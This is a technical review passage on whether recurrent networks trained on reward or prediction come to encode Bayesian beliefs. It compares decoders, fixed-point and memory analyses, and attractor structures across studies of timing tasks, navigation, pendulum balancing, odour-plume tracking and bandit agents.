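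Since no action affects what happens next, the true value is a weighted sum of the beliefs, $V_t = \sum_k V(k)\, b_t(k)$, where $V(k)$ is the value of micro-state $k$. Hennig and colleagues built a model that is given the beliefs and learns only these weights. They compared it with GRUs that receive only the observations and are trained by temporal-difference learning, with a discount factor of 0.93. For each task, they trained 12 GRUs at each of six sizes from 2 to 100 units. The prediction errors of the trained 50-unit GRUs were nearly identical to those of the belief model, although their training did not use beliefs.

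### Reading beliefs from the hidden state

To test whether the units encoded beliefs, they fitted a linear regression from the 50 units to all 25 belief values on one session of 1,000 trials and scored it on another. They first added random noise to each unit, with a standard deviation 5% of the unit's own. Without this noise, the regression could have relied on differences far too small to matter. The main conclusions held at other noise levels.

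The regression explained 61% of the variance of the beliefs in Task 1 and 67% in Task 2, compared with 38% and 41% in the same networks before training. A second decoder, a logistic regression, estimated the true micro-state. Its log-likelihood on fresh trials was much better than with the untrained networks and close to that of the exact beliefs, which no decoder can beat on average.

Value is one number per time step, so learning to predict it does not obviously require a network to encode 25 beliefs. The increase of 23 to 26 percentage points is evidence that training made more of the belief linearly decodable. Units in the untrained networks already responded at characteristic times after an odour or reward, which provides most of what is needed to track elapsed time.

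Part of the score is also easy to achieve because the process spends about 8 of every 28 steps in state 25, far more than in any other micro-state. In Task 1, a readout that detected only whether the process was in state 25 would explain about 24% of the total variance. Reporting accuracy separately for each micro-state would show how much of the remaining score comes from uncertain moments late in the delay, when a belief differs most from a record of the last observation.

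### Fixed points and the time to return

Beliefs also have dynamics. A belief in state 25 stays there until an observation arrives, so state 25 is a fixed point. It is the only fixed point in Task 2, because the belief must return there after fourteen steps without a reward. Task 1 never omits a reward, so its beliefs are undefined after the fourteenth step. If a reward were omitted, an observer could wait forever, which would add a second fixed point, or eventually give up.

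Hennig and colleagues looked for fixed points by starting each network from 20 states it had visited and running it without observations until its state nearly stopped changing. All but two of the trained networks had a single fixed point, corresponding to the wait between trials. The other two, both Task 1 networks, also had a fixed point for the period after an odour. This method misses saddles. The stopping rule was also fairly loose, allowing movement of up to 0.003 per step, so the second point in those two networks may have been a region of slow movement rather than a true fixed point.

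The number of fixed points agrees with the beliefs but is weak evidence of learning, because Task 1 permits one or two, and a random GRU whose activity dies away between inputs also has one. The time a network takes to return to its fixed point is more informative. The researchers started each network that had a single fixed point at that state, presented one odour, and counted the steps until the squared distance from the fixed point fell below 0.001. They called this the odour memory, and measured a reward memory in the same way. The belief takes 15 steps to return after an odour in Task 2, and about 10 steps after a reward in either task.

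Every Task 1 network had a longer odour memory than every Task 2 network. This is the study's best dynamical result, because the networks shared an architecture and training algorithm, and the tasks differed only in that Task 2 omitted 10% of rewards. Only training with omissions constrained the networks' later activity to return on time. A decoder fitted and scored on Task 1 trials could not have revealed this difference, since those trials never continue past the fourteenth step without a reward.

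Hennig and colleagues summarised each network with one number, its odour memory minus its reward memory. This difference was positive in every trained network, as it is for beliefs, and it separated the trained networks from the untrained ones.

### Random networks with a fitted readout

The untrained networks described so far used PyTorch's default random weights, which make activity fade quickly. A fairer control is an echo state network, which keeps its random recurrent weights fixed and trains only a linear readout. Hennig and colleagues made one from a GRU by setting the biases to zero and using a random orthogonal recurrent matrix scaled by a factor called the gain. They used temporal-difference learning to train the readout, which maps the hidden state to the value estimate.

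For a range of gains, 50-unit networks of this kind predicted value in Task 2 nearly as well as fully trained GRUs, and their prediction errors showed the same pattern as dopamine. Linear decoders could also recover beliefs and micro-states from the networks' activity. The random activity after each observation rises and falls at different rates in different units, and a weighted sum of enough such curves can approximate almost any function of elapsed time.

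But their dynamics were quite unlike those of beliefs. At a gain of 1.9, among the best for predicting value, the hidden state took about 200 steps to return after an odour, compared with 15 for the belief. It took about as long to return after a reward, so the average difference between the odour and reward memories was zero.

The equations from the earlier section on linearisation explain such long memories. With zero biases and no input, the origin is a fixed point, and both gates equal 0.5 there. If the candidate's recurrent matrix is orthogonal apart from the gain $g$, the eigenvalues at the origin are

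$$\lambda = 0.5 + 0.25\,g\,e^{i\theta},$$

with a different angle $\theta$ for each. At $g = 1.9$ the largest is close to 0.975, which gives a time constant of about 40 steps, the same as for the one-unit GRU with a weight of 1.9. Two hundred steps is five such time constants. At $g = 0.9$ the longest time constant is only about 3 steps, and at $g = 2$ the origin is on the edge of instability. A well-chosen gain therefore gives the network a long memory of every input, whatever the task.

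A full trial lasts about 28 steps on average, so 200 steps cover about seven trials. During the task, the next odour arrives long before the random network's hidden state can settle, so the state contains overlapping traces of several earlier odours and rewards, which the readout has to cancel. A trained GRU mostly clears these traces between trials, so it starts each trial from nearly the same state. The two kinds of network can give almost the same value estimates and still differ in how they would respond if the wait were suddenly much longer or an extra odour appeared.

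### Networks too small for a belief

Trained networks with only two units showed the opposite disagreement. They too learned to predict value, with errors that matched the belief model's. But the linear readout explained much less of the variance in beliefs than in larger networks, and the state decoder did worse. The difference between odour and reward memory still resembled the belief model's in trained networks of every size.

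| Task 2 network | Value prediction | Linear readout of beliefs | Odour memory minus reward memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 50 units | Matches the belief model | 67% of variance | Positive in every network |
| Trained, 2 units | Matches the belief model | Much poorer | Positive |
| Random, default weights, 50 units | Poorer | 41% of variance | Not reliably positive |
| Random, gain of 1.9, 50 units | Nearly as good as trained | Beliefs can be recovered | About zero on average |

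The two-unit result shows that predicting value in this task doesn't require the full belief to be linearly available, though the belief may still be present in another form. A linear readout of two units can vary in only two directions, and in either task the best two-dimensional approximation of the beliefs explains only about 30% of their variance. A two-unit network could track time perfectly by moving along a curve, with one point for each step, and the regression would still score below that limit. The state decoder's lower score is better evidence of lost information, since a logistic regression can separate many states arranged around a convex curve. A nonlinear decoder would be a useful further check.

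Two-unit networks thus pass the memory-based test even though beliefs cannot be read linearly from them, while random networks fail it even though beliefs can be. The test seems to detect training on the task's timing rather than beliefs. To predict value well, a network must track time for up to 14 steps after an odour and about 10 after a reward, whether or not it represents 25 probabilities.

### How far the memory statistic can be trusted

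Hennig and colleagues suggest that the dynamical view may be the more robust sign of a task-specific representation, because it separated trained from untrained networks most reliably. That is true on these tasks. In a random network, odour and reward are interchangeable inputs of the same size, so the memory difference is about equally likely to be positive or negative. The chance that all 12 networks in a group have a positive difference is then about 1 in 4,000.

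But they derived the statistic from the particular delays of these tasks, after examining the networks' behaviour. If the longest reward delay were 8 steps instead of 14, a belief-like network should have a negative difference. A maze may have no comparable pair of observations. The statistic also uses only the sign of the difference, so a network that returned 40 steps after an odour and 20 after a reward would count as belief-like, although the correct times are 15 and 10. Comparing the whole course of the return would be a stricter test.

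The measurement has two further weaknesses. First, its threshold is a fixed distance, so a stronger push gives a longer memory even if the decay is no slower. With a time constant of 4 steps, an odour that pushed the state twice as far as a reward would have a memory about 3 steps longer than the reward's. Second, the reward memory comes from a reward presented at the resting point without an odour before it, which cannot happen in either task. The network may therefore respond to it differently than to a reward in a normal trial.

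The decoder scores are still weak evidence of what training changed. A belief score of 0.67 would be hard to interpret without the untrained control's 0.41, and even that control was too weak, since beliefs could be read out well from untrained networks with a better random initialisation. The decoder measured how much could be recovered from the hidden state, but in these networks the effect of training was visible in the dynamics.

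### Two reward blocks and one fixed point

A further task tested whether the networks could hold a belief across trials. Rewards were small (1 unit) or large (10 units) in blocks of five trials, and no cue marked the start of a new block. The beliefs covered 44 micro-states, 22 for each kind of block. Hennig and colleagues computed the belief about the block from the most recent reward alone. This simplifies the exact posterior, because a new block may be about to start, but it clearly predicts that the belief should have two fixed points, one for the wait in each kind of block.

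The trained GRUs again matched the belief model's prediction errors, and decoders could recover beliefs and states. In a plot showing 68% of the variance in an example network, the hidden state followed separate paths in the two kinds of block and settled in two different places. Only the small-reward resting place was a fixed point, because in a longer run without observations the state eventually drifted there from the other one.

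The drift was slow enough to be harmless, because the two paths stayed apart for at least 65 steps, the longest wait in the training data. A strict count of fixed points would indicate that the network lacked the belief's structure, while the decoder and the two-dimensional plot would both suggest that it had it. The second interpretation is correct for the waits used in training, but not for an indefinitely long one.

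### Mutual information in agents that act

All these networks only watched. Lambrechts and colleagues studied agents whose choices do affect what they observe next, and asked whether their hidden states come to carry information about beliefs. They used Q-learning, in which the network estimates the best achievable return for each action. They trained five kinds of recurrent network, including GRUs, on T-Mazes and on a task where the agent climbs a mountain using only noisy readings of its altitude. Their measure was the mutual information between hidden state $h$ and belief $b$,

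$$I(h; b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(h, b)}{p(h)\,p(b)}\right],$$

which is zero if the two are independent and counts nonlinear relations as well as linear ones. A separate neural network estimated a lower bound on it by learning to tell matching pairs of hidden state and belief from shuffled pairs.

In the T-Maze with a fifty-step corridor, the agent can be in any of 51 cells with the treasure up or down. This gives 102 equally likely states under the best policy, so the maximum mutual information is $\log_2 102$, or 6.67 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits. Mutual information and return rose together during training, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return. For GRUs, the linear correlation between the two was 0.85 in this maze. It was lower in the mountain tasks, and the rank correlation in the simpler of these was only 0.14.

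The total in bits does not separate position from the cue, which is the distinction that matters most at the junction. Position accounts for 5.67 of the 6.67 bits and the cue for only 1. An agent that encoded its exact position but not the cue would score 5.67 bits, above the apparent threshold of 5, but could only guess which way to turn. A network that estimates returns does need to track its position, because with a discount factor of 0.98 the treasure is worth 4 at the junction and about 1.46 at the start. An agent trained only to choose actions would have less need to do so.

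The agent's behaviour may also confound the rise during training. A poor agent may spend most of its time near the start, where its beliefs vary less, and this lowers the maximum mutual information whatever the network has learned. To check, Lambrechts and colleagues measured GRUs on histories produced by increasingly random behaviour. When actions are completely random, the policy no longer affects which histories occur, so any increase must come from the network. Mutual information was lower in this case than under the agent's own policy, but it still rose during training.

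They then added one or four irrelevant variables that drifted at random and that the agent observed with noise. During training, the hidden states gained information about the relevant beliefs and lost information about the irrelevant ones. Both trends continued long after a T-Maze agent had reached the best policy, so two agents with equal returns can have quite different hidden states if one has trained for longer. With four irrelevant variables, the network still held more bits about them than about the maze, because there was much more to describe. Comparing raw bits between variables would therefore be misleading here, but the opposite trends are good evidence that the network selects relevant information.

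Mutual information measures content, so it doesn't indicate whether a belief is easy to read out or how the network updates it. In principle, hidden states that differ only in the tenth decimal place are distinguishable, so a random network without noise could have nearly the maximum mutual information. The estimate is lower only because the estimator must learn to detect the relation from a finite sample. The estimator is therefore better seen as a flexible decoder than as a complete measure of what the state contains, and it needs the same untrained-network control.

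### Can each system simulate the other?

A belief can be decodable at every moment while the hidden state also records much that the belief discards. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested for this by treating the network and the Bayes-optimal algorithm as two machines and asking whether each could simulate the other. Suppose machine $N$ updates its state $s$ by $g_N(s, x)$ on input $x$ and produces the output $f_N(s, x)$. Machine $M$ simulates $N$ if some map $\phi$ from the states of $N$ to those of $M$ satisfies

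$$\phi(g_N(s,x)) = g_M(\phi(s), x) \quad\text{and}\quad f_N(s,x) = f_M(\phi(s), x).$$

Under such a map, translating a state and then updating it gives the same result as updating it first and then translating it, and the outputs also match. If such maps exist in both directions, the machines are computationally equivalent.

Coin flips show why the direction of the mapping matters. To predict the next flip of a coin with unknown bias, an optimal predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails, so it is in the same state after heads, tails, then heads as after tails, heads, then heads. A network may end up in different states after these two sequences. Both states can easily be mapped to the same counts, but the counts can't be mapped back, because the same input would have to produce two different outputs. After 20 flips, about a million possible sequences share only 21 possible pairs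 of counts.

Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs, not GRUs, on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. They reduced the network's state to as many principal components as the optimal algorithm has variables, then trained a small neural network to approximate $\phi$, the map between the network's state and the algorithm's, in each direction. They measured the error in the translated state and how much the output changed when the translated state replaced the original.

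The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents. Translating from network to optimal algorithm also worked well for both states and outputs, but translating in the other direction often produced noticeably different outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks kept distinctions the task doesn't need, as in the coin example, because nothing in training rewards a minimal state. The differences could also come from the procedure. To place an optimal state in the network, they set the leading principal components from the map and replaced every other component with its average. Averaging a low-variance component that affected the action would change the output even if the network stored nothing unnecessary.

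The untrained control led to the same conclusion as the echo state networks. In the bandit tasks, the error in the translated states was often no higher before training than after, probably because a large random network gives nearly every history its own state, from which a flexible map can calculate the counts. The leading components also held 93% to 98% of the variance before training and 88% to 97% afterwards, so the networks had not learned this low dimensionality. The test differs from an ordinary nonlinear decoder because it also compares outputs and requires the translation to work in both directions.

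### Training on prediction instead of reward alone

Hennig and colleagues left open whether other training objectives, such as predicting the next observation, would also produce beliefs. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) used the simulation test to address this question in agents that act. They compared a conventional meta-reinforcement learning agent, in which reward trains the whole network, with an agent split into two parts. One part is a recurrent encoder that passes its summary of the history through a narrow layer and learns by predicting the next observation and reward. The other is a policy network that chooses actions from that summary. The policy's training signal never reaches the encoder.

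The tasks included bandits with fixed or changing payoffs and the Tiger problem, where the agent can listen, at a penalty of 1, before opening one of two doors. One door hides a reward of 10 and the other a penalty of 100. Across the tasks, the predictive agent's summary was closer to the exact belief than the conventional agent's representation was, even when both had learned the best policy. On the two-armed bandit, the predictive agent had the lowest state and output errors in both directions of translation.

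In one harder task, the training objective also affected behaviour. One of ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the others gave 1. An eleventh arm gave at most 1, but its reward identified the best arm; a reward of 0.3, for example, meant the third arm. The best strategy gives up a little reward at the start to learn which arm to pull from then on. Only the predictive agent learned the optimal policy and representation in tasks that required such deliberate information seeking. However, its objective explicitly rewards a compact and predictive summary, so finding a belief in this agent is less surprising than finding one in a network trained on reward alone.

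*Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* models the cortex as a recurrent network that learns to predict observations, while a separate reinforcement-learning system handles values and actions. The combined model reproduced the data from animal experiments. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, extended the work on value-trained networks to an experiment that weakened the link between a cue and its reward while recording dopamine activity in mice. For navigation, *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* compares recurrent agents with an agent that receives its beliefs from an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing position from noisy measurements. Because that agent's beliefs are known, this design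 could extend the comparison with beliefs to continuous movement, where exact Bayesian answers are rarely available.

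## Fixed points and attractors in agents that navigate, choose and balance

For most agents that act, nobody can compute an exact belief to compare with the hidden state, so studies of their dynamics usually start from what the task requires the agent to remember. An agent that must remember one of four landmarks should need four stable points, and one that must track its position in a room should need a plane of stable points.

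### Navigation by position or by landmark

Xu and Barak (2020), in *Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attractors*, studied an agent in a square arena of 15 by 15 cells. The agent sees only the eight cells around it, so most places look the same, and a context signal indicates which of two locations holds the reward. Each trial starts from a random cell and a random hidden state. The network has 512 ungated units. At each step, a unit's new value is the average of its old value and a tanh of its inputs, much like a GRU with its update gate fixed at 0.5. A linear readout estimates the value of the four moves.

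Training had two stages. In the first, the agent moved at random through arenas of different sizes while gradient descent adjusted the recurrent weights so that linear readouts could decode mainly position in PosNet networks, and the last wall the agent had encountered in MemNet networks. RandNet networks skipped this stage. In the second stage, Q-learning trained only the readout of action values, separately for each of seven tasks.

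Reward therefore never changed the recurrent weights, and position can, unsurprisingly, be decoded from PosNet. The open questions were how the dynamics hold the position and whether this helps with the tasks.

To find the attractors, Xu and Barak recorded hidden states as the agent moved about and labelled each with the agent's position and last wall. They then ran the network for more steps from each state, a procedure they call relaxation. The agent never stands still, so there was no natural choice of a single action to hold constant as input. They used the average of all four actions, which the agent never receives during a task. The leak alone halves a stored value at every step, so any difference between two states that lasts twenty steps must be supported by the recurrent weights.

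Too few relaxation steps leave traces of recent observations in the hidden states, and too many let a sheet of slowly changing states collapse onto the few true fixed points within it. Xu and Barak used a decoder to choose the number of steps. For each hidden state on a new trajectory, they found the 15 nearest relaxed states and predicted the agent's position from the positions associated with them. In PosNet, accuracy began to fall after about 25 steps, which they took as a sign that the states were moving toward irrelevant fixed points.

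The fall in accuracy also suggests that the position memory lasts about 25 steps, whereas on an exact plane attractor accuracy would level off. An agent walking straight across a 15-cell arena reaches a wall within 14 steps, so this memory probably lasts long enough for most trips between walls.

Xu and Barak examined one typical network of each kind. RandNet had no slow points. MemNet's states converged to four separate points, one for each wall, with no spatial order. PosNet's states formed a smooth map of position, but the last wall still shifted them, so they lay closer to four approximate planes than to one. An LSTM version of MemNet had slow regions instead of distinct points, though Xu and Barak suspect that longer relaxation would have produced points.

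These differences corresponded to differences in performance. PosNet networks did better when obstacles appeared in random places, where knowing its coordinates helps an agent get around them. MemNet networks did better in stretched arenas, because a sequence of moves from wall to wall works at any size. One PosNet network scored 0.73 with a randomly placed bar and −0.36 in an arena stretched both ways, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible time and −1 means failure on every trial. An agent with one module of each kind and a selector to choose between them handled both kinds of task more flexibly than any single network.

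The attractor analysis was slow, so Xu and Barak used a linear model for the whole set of networks. They moved the agent through an endless arena with a single wall and measured how much of the hidden state's variance was explained by position and how much by the wall's identity. Grouping the networks by these two measures gave the same groups, and the measures correlated with performance and took orders of magnitude less time to compute. The linear analysis was enough to identify which variable a network emphasises, but it couldn't show that position lies on a drifting sheet while the wall's identity sits at stable points. Like PCA, it could also miss a low-variance memory.

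It is still unclear whether reward alone would produce such attractors. When Xu and Barak trained whole networks by Q-learning, the networks failed on the tasks that depend on relations between landmarks, and needed about ten times as many trials on the task where wall colour gives the context. They compared performance and transfer to other tasks, but not attractors. It would also have been useful to shift the hidden state from one of MemNet's four points to another and see whether the agent then moved as if it had met a different wall.

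### Balancing a pendulum

*Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers* (Huang, Singh and Rajan, 2024) uses reward to train the recurrent weights. The agent applies torque to a pendulum to balance it upright. An ungated recurrent network of 64 units feeds a policy network and a value network, and training took 100 policy-gradient updates. In the partially observable version, the agent sees only the pendulum's angle and has to infer its speed from successive angles.

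During training, the hidden states settled into a ring in the first two principal components, ordered by the pendulum's angle. A stable fixed point appeared first and gradually moved to the part of the ring corresponding to the upright position. An unstable fixed point appeared later and ended up at the part corresponding to hanging straight down. A physical pendulum without a controller has the opposite stability, since it falls away from upright and comes to rest hanging.

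Recorded states can form a ring without being a ring attractor, which would have a fixed point at every angle. With one stable and one unstable fixed point, the natural interpretation is that the state flows around the ring from "hanging" to "upright". PCA and RSA could show the same circle in both cases, but the fixed points distinguish them. Decoding the angle would add very little, because the angle is an input. The agent has to work out the speed from memory, and the published analyses don't locate the speed in the hidden state.

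Huang and colleagues also found, across five training runs, that the closer the stable fixed point was to its final location, the less reward the agent still had to gain. They present this as a direct link between the geometry and performance, but the evidence is weaker than that, because the distance and the remaining gain are both zero at the end of training by definition. Anything that settles gradually as the agent learns would show a similar correlation. A better test would be to shift the fixed point in a trained network, perhaps by changing a bias, and measure the loss of reward.

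The network's five longest time constants rose early in training and then fell. Huang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network first gathered information widely and then kept only what the task needed. That is plausible, since estimating speed takes only a few recent angles. But time constants don't measure which information the hidden state contains. Decoding old angles from the hidden state at each stage of training would show whether the network had discarded them.

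### Tracking an odour plume

Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, used the same size and type of network on a harder problem. A simulated insect has to find the source of an odour carried by a wind that changes direction. At each step it observes the wind relative to its heading and the local odour concentration, then chooses how far to turn and how fast to move. Episodes last up to 300 steps, or 12 seconds. The researchers trained 14 agents with PPO and analysed the best five.

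The activity was low-dimensional, with five to eight principal components explaining 90% of the variance of the 64 units. The search for fixed points found none, but at least one must exist for any frozen input. With the input frozen, a tanh network maps the cube of states between −1 and 1 continuously into itself, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a map has a fixed point. The result is better interpreted as meaning that no fixed point organises the states these agents visit.

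The structure of the hidden states depended on what the agent was doing. While it was following the plume, the states formed a funnel. While it was trying to recover a plume it had just lost, they had no clear shape. In the "lost" phase, after more than about a second without odour, the agent flew in spirals or swung from side to side, and its hidden state followed an approximate limit cycle. Four of the five agents showed both the funnel and the cycle. The boundaries between phases came from visual inspection of the trajectories, and the "lost" phase started 25 to 38 steps after the last odour, depending on the agent.

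An agent that flies in circles also receives wind readings that vary cyclically, so a cycle in its hidden state may not arise from the network alone. Li and colleagues report limit cycles in agents trained by meta-reinforcement learning and define them on the joint state of the agent and its environment.

In linear regressions testing what the plume trackers remembered, the activity of the five agents was related to a moving average of odour concentration over 6 to 12 steps, with an $R^2$ between 0.86 and 0.92. It was also related to a moving average of odour encounters over 40 to 62 steps, with an $R^2$ between 0.51 and 0.71. The time constants calculated from Jacobians along six episodes were compatible with these results. Most were under about 12 steps, and the longest in each agent was between 57 and 117. The regressions are weak evidence of learning because they had no untrained control.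 Singh and colleagues did compare the time constants with those of untrained networks, and found that training had brought them well within the length of an episode.

Behavioural evidence also supports the longer memory. Feedforward agents that received the last 2 to 12 observations did worse than the recurrent ones on every version of the task, and the gap was widest when the wind kept changing or odour was sparse. A classifier also predicted the agents' actions 10 to 18 percentage points more accurately when it received variables such as the time since the last odour as well as the current observation. So the actions depend on history, though not necessarily through the directions that the regressions found.

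### Bandits with one attractor or two

In choice tasks, the agents' dynamics are closer to the simple memories of the supervised networks. *Learning Not to Learn* (2020) trained LSTM agents by meta-reinforcement learning on bandits with a lifetime of 100 steps. In versions of the task where it was worthwhile to try the arms and learn which was better, the hidden state converged to one of two points, depending on the better arm. In versions where the best policy was always to pull the arm with the predictable reward, the dynamics seemed to have a single attractor.

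The evidence is a plot of principal components averaged over 100 episodes, and averaging can make noisy paths look as if they converge. A search for fixed points with the inputs held constant would be stronger evidence. In the first case, a decoder for the better arm would have given much the same answer. In the second, a decoder might be misleading, because rewards still enter the hidden state and could be decodable even though the agent ignores them. The single attractor fits the agent's rigid behaviour better.

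The training method may also affect which attractors appear. Maslennikov (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, reports that recurrent networks trained with reinforcement learning solved the same decision tasks differently from those trained with supervised learning. The reinforcement-learning networks developed hybrid dynamics that combined stable fixed points, which maintained the decision, with other dynamical structure. If this holds more widely, results from supervised networks are an unreliable guide to reinforcement-learning agents.

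*Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* draws a related contrast between its networks and earlier ones. Its networks learned to imitate a Bayesian observer in a task where the better option switches without warning, and their activity had both stationary and moving phases. The earlier networks learned a change-point task without a Bayesian model to copy, and had a line attractor. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differed as well as the training, and eLife's editors judged the analysis of the network dynamics incomplete.

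### Two meanings of a line attractor

Standard models of choice predict what attractors to expect. They keep a value $Q$ for each option. After choosing option $a$ instead of $b$ and receiving reward $r$, a typical model updates

$$Q_a \leftarrow Q_a + \alpha\,(r - Q_a), \qquad Q_b \leftarrow (1 - \delta)\,Q_b,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the rate of forgetting for the option not chosen. If the choice and the reward stay the same from trial to trial, the Jacobian is diagonal with entries $1 - \alpha$ and $1 - \delta$.

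Without forgetting, the second entry is 1. The chosen option's value converges to $r$ and the other option's value stays the same, so the fixed points form a line attractor. The state's position along the line stores the other option's value. With any forgetting, the only fixed point is $(r, 0)$. For $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the state approaches that point with time constants of about 2.8 and 9.5 trials.

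Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs*, use the term differently, for the set of fixed points across all possible rewards. In their two-value model with forgetting, repeatedly choosing one option leads to the fixed point $(r, 0)$, which traces a line along one axis as the reward $r$ varies. Repeatedly choosing the other option gives a perpendicular line along the other axis. In a simpler model, where a gain for one option is an equal loss for the other, the fixed points are $(r, -r)$ and $(-r, r)$, and the two lines point in opposite directions.

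The points on a line of this second kind are the states to which different inputs lead the network. The line need not store anything, because the state leaves its point as soon as the reward changes. To tell which kind a network has, one can hold one input constant, start the network from several states and check whether the states stay apart.

### Networks fitted to people and animals

Xiong and colleagues looked for these lines in networks fitted to human choices. Such a network learns to predict a person's choices and receives no reward for choosing well, so its attractors describe the person's behaviour and are not evidence of what reward training produces.

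The data came from 641 people choosing between two slot machines. Each game had four instructed trials followed by either one or six free choices. A large network first learned to predict everyone's choices, and a two-dimensional network for each person then learned to match the large network's predictions. Every two-dimensional network had two lines of fixed points. For some people the lines were roughly at right angles, so a reward from one machine barely affected the value of the other. For others they pointed in nearly opposite directions, so a good result from one machine lowered the value of the other. Since a game lasts at most ten trials and its rewards vary, the fixed points are a better guide to which way each outcome shifts a person's preferences than to where those preferences end up.

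Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted GRUs of one to four units to the choices of monkeys, rats and mice. The GRUs predicted these choices better than classical models with the same number of changing variables. In a one-unit network, the whole state is the current preference, which they measure as the log odds $L$ of choosing the first option. Plotting the change in $L$ against $L$ for each outcome therefore shows the complete dynamics.

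This plot can distinguish Bayesian inference from value learning when both explain the same behaviour. In the monkeys' task, one option was rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, with occasional reversals. For a Bayesian observer, a reward from option 1 and a missing reward from option 2 are equally good evidence that option 1 is better. Each adds $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85, to the log odds before the observer allows for a reversal. Repeating any one outcome therefore leads to one of two stable preferences. A model that learns values from reward alone also has a third attractor at indifference, because unrewarded choices weaken any existing preference.

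The network fitted to one monkey had the third attractor. In a two-unit network fitted to the same animal, without reward, the value of the chosen option drifted towards the value of the other option rather than towards zero, which neither model predicts. Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to the ordinary value model, which then predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the two-unit network. Attractor analysis was useful here because it suggested a specific rule that they could test without the network.

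### A reward-trained agent under the same analysis

Ji-An and colleagues also applied their plots to an agent trained by meta-reinforcement learning to earn reward in a two-stage task. Each first-stage choice usually leads to one particular state but sometimes to the other, and the two states give reward with different probabilities that occasionally switch. Earlier researchers had examined how often such an agent repeats a choice and concluded that it had learned model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent calculates each choice's value from a model of the transitions.

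The agent's preference dynamics looked more like those of a one-dimensional Bayesian observer, and unlike those of the animals on the same task. A decoder would have had trouble distinguishing an estimate of which state is more rewarding from a model-based value for each choice, because the two rise and fall together. The two accounts differ in how far each outcome moves the preference from a given starting point, which a decoder fitted to individual states doesn't measure.

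The agent matched the Bayesian observer only approximately. In exact inference, the preference and the outcome fully determine the size of the change, but the agent's changes fell on several parallel curves, so they also depended on earlier inputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspected the same of their own networks.

### Counting unstable fixed points

In *Neurocomputational Underpinnings of Suboptimal Beliefs in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kumar, Manoogian and colleagues asked whether fixed points could explain why some agents update their beliefs badly. Their agent moves a bucket to catch bags dropped by a hidden helicopter. In one condition, the helicopter occasionally jumps to a new place, so the agent should move the bucket after a surprising bag. In the other, the helicopter drifts slowly and an occasional bag lands at random, so the agent should ignore surprising bags. They trained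 an ungated network on both conditions with an actor-critic algorithm and gave it a signal indicating which condition applied. They varied four training settings, such as the discount factor, and used 50 random starts for each combination.

Agents with more unstable fixed points in the jump condition than in the random-bag condition tended to update more appropriately. The number of stable points had no such relation to behaviour. Kumar and colleagues suggest that good agents use the unstable directions to amplify surprising inputs when the helicopter may have jumped. They found that some nearby hidden states moved along those directions.

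However, the effect is small, with correlations between 0.1 and 0.2 (1% to 4% of the variance) for three of the four settings and close to zero for the fourth. A training setting could also change the behaviour and the number of fixed points separately. The search for fixed points held the condition signal on and set every other input to zero. Taken literally, these inputs place both the bucket and the last bag at the far left of the range, which may poorly represent the situations where the agent makes most of its decisions.

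The agent sees its bucket at every step, and the bucket is already at the agent's last estimate of the helicopter's position. It also sees where the last bag fell. Much of the memory is therefore outside the network, which reduces the need for the line attractor that one might otherwise expect for a continuous, hidden position. It also means that an accurate decoder for the estimated position might recover little more than the current input.

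### What the task demands and what the network supplies

| Agent | What it has to remember | Structure found | What a decoder alone would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| PosNet (Xu and Barak) | Position | About four slow sheets | Position, but not its drift |
| MemNet (Xu and Barak) | Last wall | Four points | Last wall, but not its stability |
| Pendulum, angle only | Recent angles | One stable and one unstable point on a ring | The angle, which is already an input |
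| Plume tracker | Recent odour | Cycle and funnel | Most of what is known about its memory |
| Bandit agent | Better arm | Two points, or one if learning doesn't pay | The better arm, if learning pays |
| Two-stage agent | Which state pays better | Nearly Bayesian preference dynamics | Little that separates the rival accounts |
| Bucket agent | Helicopter's position | Many unstable points | Possibly just the bucket's position |

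Attractors best suit the tasks given to MemNet and the bandit agent, which had to remember one of a few alternatives that the current observation didn't reveal. In the plume and bucket tasks, the agent keeps receiving new observations that depend partly on its own movements, so there is less need for the hidden state to settle. Before interpreting a missing attractor as a missing memory, a researcher could fit the same decoder to the current observation alone. If it does as well as the decoder fitted to the hidden state, there is little need for the network to store that variable.

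## Cycles in the joint dynamics of agent and environment

A search for fixed points freezes the input, which cuts the agent off from its environment. In the pendulum agent of Huang and colleagues, the network had a stable fixed point where the physical pendulum has an unstable one, so studying either one alone would not show how the two behave together. Feedback between agent and environment also affects learning. Ger and Barak, in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, found that otherwise identical recurrent networks follow markedly different learning trajectories depending on whether their outputs affect their later inputs.

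A cycle can exist in the pair without existing in either part. Let $h$ be a one-unit memory and $s$ a position, with

$$h_{t+1} = 0.5\,h_t + s_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t - 0.5\,h_t.$$

If the position is frozen, the memory settles at a stable fixed point, and if the memory stays at zero, the position never changes. Coupled, they have eigenvalues $0.75 \pm 0.66i$, which have magnitude 1, so they oscillate indefinitely with a period of about 8.7 steps. An analysis of the network alone would miss this oscillation, which isn't a limit cycle because its amplitude depends on the starting state.

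### Ordinary steps and resets

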